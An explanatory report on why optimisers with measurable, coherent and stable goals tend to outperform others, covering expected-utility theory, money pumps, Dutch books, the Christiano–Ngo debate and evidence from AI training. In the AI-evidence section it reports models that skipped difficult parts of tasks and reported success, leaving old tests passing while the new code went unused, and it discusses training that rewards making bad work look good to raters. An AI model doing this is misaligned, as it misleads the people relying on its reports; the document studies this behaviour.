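# Why optimisers with stable, well-defined goals outperform others at pursuing measurable objectives

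## The claim and the concepts it depends on

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or designs by how well they score on some objective. Examples include a company that sets its prices to increase profit and a machine-learning procedure that adjusts a model to reduce its error. Some optimisers outcompete others, and one possible reason is the kind of goal they have. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gave this explanation in a 2021 online exchange with Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field. Christiano argued that firms, governments and people all pursue a mix of objectives, and that those who pursue easily measured ones are more successful and so control a growing share of resources. He attributed their advantage "primarily" to "internal coherence / stability".

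Christiano was explaining how AI might come to steer the long-run future in directions people dislike, but the claim applies to optimisers of every kind and does not depend on competition intensifying. A measurable objective here is a goal whose attainment somebody can check easily and soon enough to guide the next attempt. Quarterly profit is an example, whereas wisdom can't be checked this way.

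### Three claims in one

The argument contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Measurable goals are easier to pursue, because quick feedback lets an agent correct its mistakes.
2. Agents with consistent preferences waste less, because they do not pay to undo their own choices.
3. Agents whose goals persist achieve more of them than agents whose goals drift.

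An optimiser can have a measurable goal and still pursue it inconsistently or keep replacing it. A bakery chain with a profit target can tell from its accounts within weeks whether a new loaf pays, while a charity that aims to strengthen community life in its town may never find out whether its choir helped. But suppose the chain's sales team cuts prices whenever it has more influence, and the finance team then raises them again, though nothing in the market has changed. If each change costs £5,000 in new menus and signs, the chain spends money only to return to its original prices, even though its profit is as measurable as ever. A chain that changes owners every two years may also chase profit, then market share, then the number of shops. It can measure all three and still make little progress on any of them.

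The charity can have the coherent, stable goals that the bakery lacks. Its trustees may rank every pair of proposed projects without contradiction and hold to the founder's mission for eighty years, yet have no idea whether it is working. Coherence and stability can also occur separately. If a new board arrives each January with its own consistent ranking, the charity is coherent in any one year but unstable over ten. If the same board has always preferred the choir to the garden, the garden to the youth club and the youth club to the choir, its preferences are stable but incoherent, because they run in a circle.

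When the bakery grows and the charity does not, we cannot tell from the growth alone which property was responsible. Christiano's "primarily" adds the claim that measurable goals help mostly by making an agent coherent and stable. That is plausible for the bakery, since sales and finance can use one number to settle a dispute. But quick feedback might also help directly, by showing which loaf sells, even in a firm with no disputes. If measurable goals help mostly through coherence and stability, an agent that gets these from another source could pursue a vague goal with little handicap, but if the benefit comes mostly from feedback, the handicap remains however coherent the agent is.

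### Preferences and utility

People call an organisation coherent when its parts work towards the same goal. Unless otherwise stated, this report uses a stricter, mathematical definition, under which an agent is coherent when its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.

The theory starts from a preference relation, which is one agent's ranking of options. Write A ≽ B when the agent considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, and the symbol is A ∼ B. The options include lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Four axioms constrain the ranking:

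- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. This excludes the board that goes round from choir to garden to youth club.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C. However bad C is, a small enough risk of it is worth running for something better than B.
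- Independence: for any C, and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the ranking alone.

A utility function u assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, but the numbers represent only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why nobody should average such numbers. If one gamble has even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Relabelling the top outcome 10 instead of 5 raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison even though the agent's ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed.

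Preferences over lotteries supply the missing scale. In the same entry's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. A coherent traveller must then prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), which is worth 0.4, to an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, which is worth 0.375.

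These sums are expected utilities. If L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω, then

EU(L) = Σ L(ω) · u(ω),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the option for which this figure is highest. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that satisfying the four axioms and maximising expected utility come to the same thing. For a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation ≽ on lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M,

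L ≽ M ⇔ Σ L(ω) · u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) · u(ω).

The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b works as well as u for any positive a. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

The proof builds u from the best and worst outcomes, much as the example did. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees a gamble between the best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence allows every outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble. Any lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers whichever lottery offers the larger chance.

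In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) interprets the result to mean that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. The agent need not calculate anything or have heard of utility.

The theorem also applies only to agents who satisfy the axioms, and it gives no reason why anyone should. The axioms need separate arguments, and some are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with cyclic preferences poorer than it began. Levine suggests that competition may for this reason select for agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. Continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for $10. This sounds wrong to many people, even though they would take such a risk by crossing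 a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

The economist Maurice Allais described a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. It involves two choices, each settled by a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays a certain $2,400. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is identical except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the option that could pay $2,500. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so independence requires the same answer both times. No utility function over the dollar prizes fits both preferences, yet many people who see the conflict still find nothing irrational in them.

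Completeness may be the weakest of the four axioms. An agent might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, which is different from rating the options equally. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for such agents. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok) showed that if the other standard axioms hold, a set of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences where a single function cannot. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

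Almost any behaviour can pass as coherent if an observer describes the outcomes finely enough. If the Allais chooser counts "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing", the two choices no longer conflict. The bakery's managers could likewise claim to value a change of prices for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that if such redescription is always allowed, expected-utility theory sets no standard that an agent could fail to meet. So the claim that coherent agents do better has content only if someone fixes the description of outcomes before looking at the behaviour.

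Even a perfect fit with the axioms would leave most of Christiano's argument open. No axiom requires outcomes to be observable, so "strengthen community life" can have a utility function as exact as profit's. All four axioms concern preferences at one moment, so an agent may satisfy them every day while its utility function changes. Nor does satisfying them make an agent competent. The theorem takes probabilities as given, but a real firm has to estimate them, and a firm with coherent preferences can still go bankrupt if it is wrong about what customers want. Levine considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback, since exact maximisation means searching an exponentially large space of possible futures. Any real agent can only approximate the ideal, so for firms and AI systems the useful question is how coherent they are.

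### Outperform by what yardstick?

"Outperform" can mean at least three things: to achieve one's own goal better, to score higher on a metric someone else applies, or to survive and control a larger share of resources. Arguments about coherence often switch from one of these meanings to another.

In a money pump, an agent loses by its own preferences, so the standard for judging it is its own goal. The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the utilities of two agents have no common scale. Two travellers may agree on every ranking of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, lotteries included, even though the trips range from torment to bliss for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. Without some further assumption, we can use this standard to compare an agent only with what the same agent might have done instead. We can show that the bakery wasted money on menus,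 but not that it fulfils its purpose better than the charity fulfils its own.

An outside metric allows comparison between agents, but it favours those that want what it measures. If we judge both organisations by profit, the bakery's win is unsurprising. In such comparisons, the claim that optimisers with measurable goals do better at measurable objectives is close to trivial. It becomes interesting when the competitors all want the same thing, as with two bakeries that share a profit target, one of which has feuding departments. It is also interesting when the metric is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, the charity might track attendance at choir practice, which might rise while community life stays the same.

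Christiano uses the third yardstick when he talks about a growing share of resources, which explains part of his disagreement with Ngo. Ngo objected that easily measured goals win only where success depends on people who watch the metrics. Where success depends on real outcomes, he argued, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that making money and surviving over the long term are easily measured goals too, and that firms exploit the continuity between these goals and their short-term proxies. Both can be right, since Ngo's company scores well on an outside metric but badly on survival, while Christiano's has made survival the goal. But Christiano's reply stretches the meaning of "measurable". Whether a firm lasts fifty years is easy to check in the fiftieth year, but that is too late to guide its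 decisions. Until then, its managers have to rely on proxies that may mislead them in the way Ngo described.

Wasting less also doesn't always lead to controlling more resources. A charity that closes after ridding one district of a disease, its only purpose, has fully achieved its goal but no longer controls any resources. Coherence increases an agent's share of resources only if the agent has a use for them and keeps reinvesting its gains to get more. For example, a bakery that pays all its profit to its owners won't open a second shop, even if it never wastes anything.

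## The case that measurable goals are easier to pursue

People can get better at something without understanding it. They try many strategies, score the results, keep the best strategy and try variations on it. A baker who has never studied chemistry can improve a loaf this way. The method needs a score that arrives soon and tends to be higher for strategies that serve the goal better.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) uses a voter called Bob to illustrate why measurable goals are easier to pursue. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different appeals and see which ones work. Or they can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for something that would win his vote. With a good enough model, they can test ten thousand appeals before trying one on Bob.

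Helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice means working out whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. The helper can think of things to try, such as summarising her record or having Bob argue with a friend who opposes her. But these are hard to score, because Alice's effect on society takes years to appear, many other causes affect the same outcome, and nobody sees what her opponent would have done. Asking Bob whether he feels better informed gives a quick score, but a slick leaflet might score higher than an honest summary. Christiano concludes that trial and error won't work here. The helper still needs data, but also has to understand the problem well enough to know how to learn from them.

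The essay lists other pairs of easy and hard goals, such as reducing reported crime and reducing actual crime, or increasing wealth on paper and increasing control over resources. The two goals in each pair are close enough for people to use the easy one as a proxy for the hard one. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the easy goal and the hard one, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies.

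### How much a good score is worth

A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a campaigner has n strategies, whose true values G follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She can't observe G. She has only a score S, on the same scale, whose correlation with G is r. At r = 1 the score is a perfect guide, and at r = 0 she might as well choose at random. If G and S are jointly normal, then

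G = rS + √(1 − r²) · ε,

where ε is an error with a mean of 0 that is independent of S. The campaigner picks the strategy with the highest score. Since S carries no information about ε, the error averages out to 0 for the chosen strategy, and her expected gain over a random choice is

E[G | highest S] = r · m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The good score below might be a poll of voting intentions, and the poor one a survey of how well informed people feel.

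| Strategies tried | m(n) | Gain with a good score (r = 0.9) | Gain with a poor score (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.16 |

The good score always yields three times the gain of the poor one, but the gap between their gains grows from about 1.5 to 2.3 standard deviations as the search gets larger. More search is also a bad substitute for a better score. To reach a gain of 2.26 with the poor score, the campaigner would have to try about 20 trillion strategies.

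An organisation may do better with a mediocre metric that a computer can calculate for thousands of strategies than with more accurate judgement that it can apply to only a few. Suppose a panel of experts judges strategies with a correlation of 0.9 but has time for only five. Since m(5) is 1.16, the expected gain is 1.05, slightly less than the campaigner gets by running the poor score on 10,000 strategies.

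Getting scores quickly also matters, because the method can be repeated. Suppose the campaigner tries 100 variations on the current winner every week, and each batch is as varied as the last. With the good score, she can expect to gain 22.6 after ten weeks, compared with 2.9 from testing 1,000 strategies in a single batch. No real campaign could sustain that rate, because the easy improvements run out. But someone who waits a decade for each score completes only one round in that decade, however accurate the score is.

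Sometimes a score correlates poorly with the true value only because it is noisy, and paying for more readings can fix that. If the score equals the true value plus random error, averaging 44 independent readings raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9. More readings don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. For example, surveying more people about how well informed they feel gives a more precise estimate of that feeling, but no better evidence of whether they are right.

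The calculation overstates the value of scores that track the goal poorly, because it assumes that the relation between score and goal holds equally well at the extremes, so that more search always helps. In practice, the highest scores may come from strategies that cheat the measure, as when employees game a target, in which case more search can do harm.

### A score that a group can share

The campaigner works alone and never contradicts herself, so all her gains come from feedback. Christiano, by contrast, said that measurable goals help mainly through internal coherence and stability. He didn't describe the mechanism, but it isn't hard to imagine one in a campaign with several offices.

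Suppose two campaign offices both want votes, but the eastern office believes in doorstep visits and the western office in television advertisements. They can try each method in similar towns and count the votes. The office whose method wins fewer votes may dislike the result, but it has no good reason to keep using that method. Counting votes also lets the offices compare costs. If the east pays £40 for each extra vote and the west pays £10, moving some money west wins more votes on the same budget. And if staff gradually start choosing advertisements that win design prizes, the number of votes will fall and lead someone to look for the cause.

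A group that helps voters think for themselves lacks these aids. If one faction favours public debates and another favours fact sheets, each can sincerely keep believing its own method works. The committee will probably fund the faction with more friends on it, and the policy will change when the committee's membership does. The group could even drift into campaigning for Alice because its members like her, without anyone noticing.

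A measure settles disputes only among people who accept it, though. If the western office wants to build a movement that lasts twenty years, it won't accept next month's vote count as the test. A group can also get its consistency from a respected founder or a strict chain of command, but a founder's orders can keep everyone consistently doing something useless.

### Evidence from AI systems

AI training is trial and error on an enormous scale, so the advantage of measurable goals should show up there. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. The program can check a mathematics answer against an answer key or run tests on code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in November 2025 that this is why language models improve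 faster at mathematics and programming than at strategic and creative work. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires being able to start afresh, make many attempts, and receive a reward for each. An AI could practice winning a simulated Bob's vote in this way, but it couldn't practice on his country's political future.

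Another AI researcher, Jason Wei, went further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. In the campaigner's terms, close tracking means a high r, and fast, parallel checks allow a large n. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses sophisticated guess-and-check to tackle puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. People can also make tasks easier to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing thorough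 tests before writing the program.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would have difficulty becoming popular. So the list of solved, easily verified benchmarks would be long even if AI were improving just as fast at tasks that are hard to verify.

The most striking success on a checkable goal came later, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, its mathematical library,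 certified the proof the next day after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Even here, the measure differed slightly from the goal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean confirms only that an argument establishes the statement at the top of the file. The checkers still had to make sure that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which they did by comparing it with Mathlib's version. Mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true, and no program can certify that understanding. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge chose an approach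 that adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, so the proof did not come from blind search.

Judging the same work by an easy measure and a harder one helps show how much worse AI does when checking is hard, which successes like this can't show. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes such a test. METR collected code that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written to fix real software problems, and that had passed the automated tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Four people who maintain the software then reviewed it much as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had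 adopted. Some of the AI code was badly written, and some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests. It also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but that difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were state of the art when released. METR doesn't interpret the results as a fixed limit on ability, because the models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments.

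Feedback during the work seems to matter a great deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas than on METR's usual set of tasks. He had expected a factor of about four.

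Greenblatt attributes this to two advantages of checkable tasks. Developers can train models on them, and a model can check its own work as it goes, by writing a set of tests and changing the program until it passes them. If the model goes wrong halfway through, the tests reveal the mistake, and it can usually recover. The tests steady a long AI project much as the vote count steadies a campaign with two offices. Greenblatt thinks this self-checking makes the bigger difference. In his experience, models do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their trainers can check, and the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. That lends some support to Christiano's emphasis on stability, although the tests also provide direct feedback, so it's hard to separate the two effects.

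The factor of 20 is one expert's judgement from a few demonstrations, and the tasks differ in more than how easy they are to check. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that the large projects are also easy to split up among many workers who know little about the whole. Greenblatt's trials suggest that ideas matter as well. His system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on an AI research task that was also easy to check, but where experts had already found most of the easy improvements. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

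When checks are weak, training may reward the wrong thing. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from April 2026, Greenblatt described his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On tasks that were very hard to check, mostly conceptual work and writing, the models seemed to barely try. On large tasks, they often skipped the difficult parts and reported success. He once asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but didn't make the program use them. The old tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed.

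He suspects that graders in training rewarded work that looked complete, and that the models learned to make their work look that way. These are mostly one heavy user's impressions of two models that are no longer the newest, and he was pushing them close to their limits. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on work like his, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about quality.

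Progress on hard-to-check work may also be easy to miss. In August 2026, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, the task of reproducing a published experiment in which two programs argue about which digit an image shows, before a judge that sees only six pixels. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, which made the ability seem to appear suddenly. But the paper also scored the attempts against 14 requirements, and by that measure the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that a grader without that list would have struggled to tell them apart, and the task would have looked uncheckable. This is a single example, and its requirements were easy to list because the experiment was already public, which isn't possible for a problem nobody has solved.

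It does suggest that "hard to check" is too broad a label. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* likens the usual division to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter there expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. That fits the campaigner's case, in which money could buy more readings but couldn't make them measure the right thing. Expense can still be a serious obstacle. An MIT Sloan article on the economics of checking AI output notes that AI systems now write more code than people can realistically review, and that companies often release it anyway.

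### Ngo's objections and Christiano's replies

To argue against chasing metrics, Ngo described a firm that pursues revenue growth into bankruptcy and another that wants its employees to hold beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways. He thought the second would lose to a firm whose employees think in useful ways. Similarly, a company that does everything to keep customers this month may lose them over the years. He granted that an organisation could thrive by chasing metrics if it depended on politicians who looked only at metrics. But he saw little pressure on politicians to chase them, since they ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP.

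Christiano replied that profit, growth and survival are measurable goals too. His reply relies on short-term figures predicting long-term ones. Weekly sales help to predict the year's profit, and yearly profits help to predict whether the firm will last. He added that charities often have bottom-line figures too and seem better at the goals these capture, such as recruiting donors. Short-term figures predict long-term ones better in some fields than in others. Christiano said that maximising wealth over 100 minutes is very different from maximising it over a year, and almost useless, except in areas such as day trading. There the market constantly prices what a trader holds, and the price reflects what buyers expect in future. A police force has no such price, and Ngo gave the example that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year.

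Much of this disagreement is about r, the correlation between the short-term score and long-term success. A retailer that can test 10,000 prices against this week's revenue may well beat a rival that relies on its founder's sense of sustainable growth, even if revenue is a mediocre predictor of survival. But if the highest-scoring strategy is to borrow heavily and sell below cost, the retailer goes bankrupt, as Ngo predicted. Neither of them offered data on which outcome is more common.

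Ngo also argued that innovation and exploration drive the economy more than optimising metrics does, and that innovation is hard to measure. Christiano disagreed with him about competition but didn't think the point was central. The evidence from AI is mixed. In Greenblatt's research trial, the system made little progress even though its score was easy to compute, because a score can be used to choose between ideas but not to generate them. Seven months later, Alpöge credited Claude with crucial steps in the Riemann proof, so an exactly checkable goal doesn't rule out originality. Still, a theorem defines success in advance, and nobody could have written such a definition for the first spreadsheet.

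Ngo also objected that the more general an AI's abilities, the easier it should be to train it to pursue a vague target. People can pick up unfamiliar tasks from a few examples and follow loosely worded instructions. An AI that learns to follow instructions on many short tasks might do the same on tasks that last for years, with no special bias towards what is easy to measure. Christiano answered that training might instead teach the system to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. If the system can make bad work look good, this is different from following the instructions, and a system that ignored the ratings would probably score worse in training.

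Ngo replied that people can check a finished system much more thoroughly than they can check its behaviour during training. Whole academic disciplines might spend years studying the effects of a powerful AI, and a system that had never trained on their findings would have had no practice in fooling them. Christiano expected a smaller difference between the two kinds of check. He thought developers would keep choosing training methods that produced systems that did well in the later, more thorough checks, and that it was realistic to train on 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans.

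Greenblatt's 2026 observations fit Christiano's worry better than Ngo's hope. A model that reports success on unfinished work has learned something closer to earning good ratings than to following instructions. Yet when he asked the models directly whether they had done everything, they typically answered that they hadn't. He doubts that they were pursuing apparent success as a single goal, and attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of motivations that happened to do well in training. If he is right, training on a score improved the models' scores without giving them one consistent aim.

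## The case that inconsistent preferences waste resources

An agent with conflicting motivations can do each of its tasks well and still waste effort, if what it does for one motivation keeps undoing what it did for another. Two writers on AI used this idea to argue for coherence in general. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems able to improve themselves will turn their goals into utility functions and come close to rational economic behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, set out the reasoning step by step in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

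In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. Neither he nor Yudkowsky tells anyone what to want. Preferring pineapple to onions on pizza isn't a mistake, and problems arise only when several such preferences conflict.

### Paying to go round in circles

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) but pays the dean $20 to get an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C) instead, because the salary is much higher. Suppose there is also an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B). When two salaries are only $500 apart, the academic chooses the more prestigious title, and so prefers A to B and B to C. When they are $1,000 apart, the money matters more, so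 the academic prefers C to A, and the three preferences form a cycle even though each is understandable on its own.

Suppose the dean charges one cent per swap. The academic starts with A and pays a cent to change it for C, another to change C for B, and a third to change B for A. Each trade looked like an improvement, but the academic ends up with the original contract and three cents less. Refusing every offer would have left the academic with the same contract and more money, so making the trades is a dominated strategy. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Any consistent ranking of the three contracts would prevent the loss, so the argument is not a reason to choose one ranking over another.

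An academic who foresees the offers can avoid this trap. If a refusal ends the bargaining, the best plan is to pay one cent for C and then stop, since going on would lead back to A. But the dean can still exploit the same academic with a different series of offers. The academic may pay one cent to keep A and leave at once. Otherwise the dean will offer B in exchange for A and, if the academic refuses, C in exchange for A. The academic knows they would accept C at the last step, because they prefer it to A. They would accept B at the step before to avoid ending up with C, so they pay the cent now to avoid ending up with B. They could have kept A for free by refusing both offers.

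Yudkowsky uses a similar trick against people who violate independence, as in Allais's experiment. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss beforehand that decides whether the game takes place. Suppose a switch selects the prize and is set to the $1 million. Before the toss, such a person pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the game goes ahead, they can now have the $1 million for certain, so they pay another cent to move the switch back, and end up two cents worse off than if they had left it alone. If the game doesn't go ahead, they win nothing and have still lost the first cent.

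Arguments of this kind don't support all four axioms. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on indefinitely. That may be odd, but each penny lowers the agent's risk, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Completeness is also disputed, as Elliott Thornley discusses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

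Philosophers disagree about whether money pumps reveal irrationality. Brian Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) tries to rebut money pump arguments. But an agent that loses money has less to spend on its goals, whether or not the trades were irrational.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

An agent can lose as much through inconsistent probabilities as through inconsistent preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Yudkowsky offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. Someone whose probabilities add up to only 0.9 would value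 a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99, so they would refuse to trade one apple for it and miss out on a certain gain of a tenth of an apple.

Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6, the chance that rain would stop the cricket match at 0.7, and the chance of both at 0.2. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The forecaster will buy or sell $1 bets at these prices, and returns the stake on the second kind of bet if the day is dry. An opponent sells the forecaster ten bets on rain and ten on the match stopping if it rains, and buys ten on both happening. The prices are Yudkowsky's, and the opponent makes a profit in every case:

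| Weather and match | Rain bets | Match-stops-if-rain bets | Bets on both | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match goes on | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match stops | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

As Yudkowsky acknowledges, no sensible bookmaker buys and sells at the same price, and someone eager to take your bet may know something you don't. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for longer arguments that assume only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer. He also says that his demonstrations aren't proofs, and refers readers to formal results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any rule for acting on observations either matches the behaviour of an agent that starts with some set of probabilities and updates them correctly, or does worse than a rule that matches such an agent.

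### One budget, two prices for a life

The money pump and the Dutch book both require someone to offer the trades, but an organisation can waste just as much without such a person. Suppose a hospital could save one more life for every extra $20,000 it spends on infection control, but needs $100,000 for each further life it saves through transplants. If it moves $100,000 from transplants to infection control, it loses one life and saves five, a net gain of four lives for the same total spending.

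The hospital can't go on gaining at that rate. As infection control gets more money, the cheap improvements run out and the price of saving another life rises. Transplants lose their least effective spending first, so the price there falls. Write L₁(x₁) and L₂(x₂) for the number of lives the two departments save with budgets x₁ and x₂. If returns diminish in both and each keeps some money, the hospital saves the most lives when

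L₁′(x₁) = L₂′(x₂),

meaning that the last dollar saves as many lives in one department as in the other. If the two prices meet at $50,000 a life, the hospital acts as though it had put that value on a life. It pays for whatever saves lives more cheaply and turns down whatever costs more.

Many people find such a price offensive. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator called Robert, who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry that Robert even considered the question. But those other needs may include equipment and training that also save lives. Yudkowsky imagines $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that would save 100 people. Even if Robert cares nothing for money, he can't spend the same dollar on two patients. If he saves as many lives as his budget allows, an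 observer can find a price per life that fits his choices.

Robert doesn't need to have such a price in mind. If he accepts every project that costs less than $500,000 a life and rejects every project that costs more than $600,000, any figure in between describes his choices equally well. A single price may not fit his choices exactly when projects are large. With $4 million left, he can't afford a $5 million project that would save 15 people, and may have to settle for one that saves eight.

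The same reasoning applies when an administrator values some lives more than others. Suppose one decision gives up eight elderly patients to save two children, and another gives up two children to save five elderly patients. The first makes sense only if a child is worth at least four elderly patients, and the second only if a child is worth at most two and a half. Together they save no extra children and lose three elderly patients, which is a loss at any exchange rate, provided that elderly patients count for something. Yudkowsky gets the same result with apples and oranges.

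To rule out all such losses, the administrator has to trade at one consistent rate, such as three elderly patients to a child. If the rates between all the things the hospital cares about are consistent, anyone can express the value of those things in a single unit, called utility. In this sense, trading at consistent rates amounts to acting on one scale of value, even if the people in charge would never say that a life has a price. The argument doesn't determine what the rate should be. An administrator who counts a child as worth ten elderly patients can be just as consistent as one who counts a child and an elderly patient equally.

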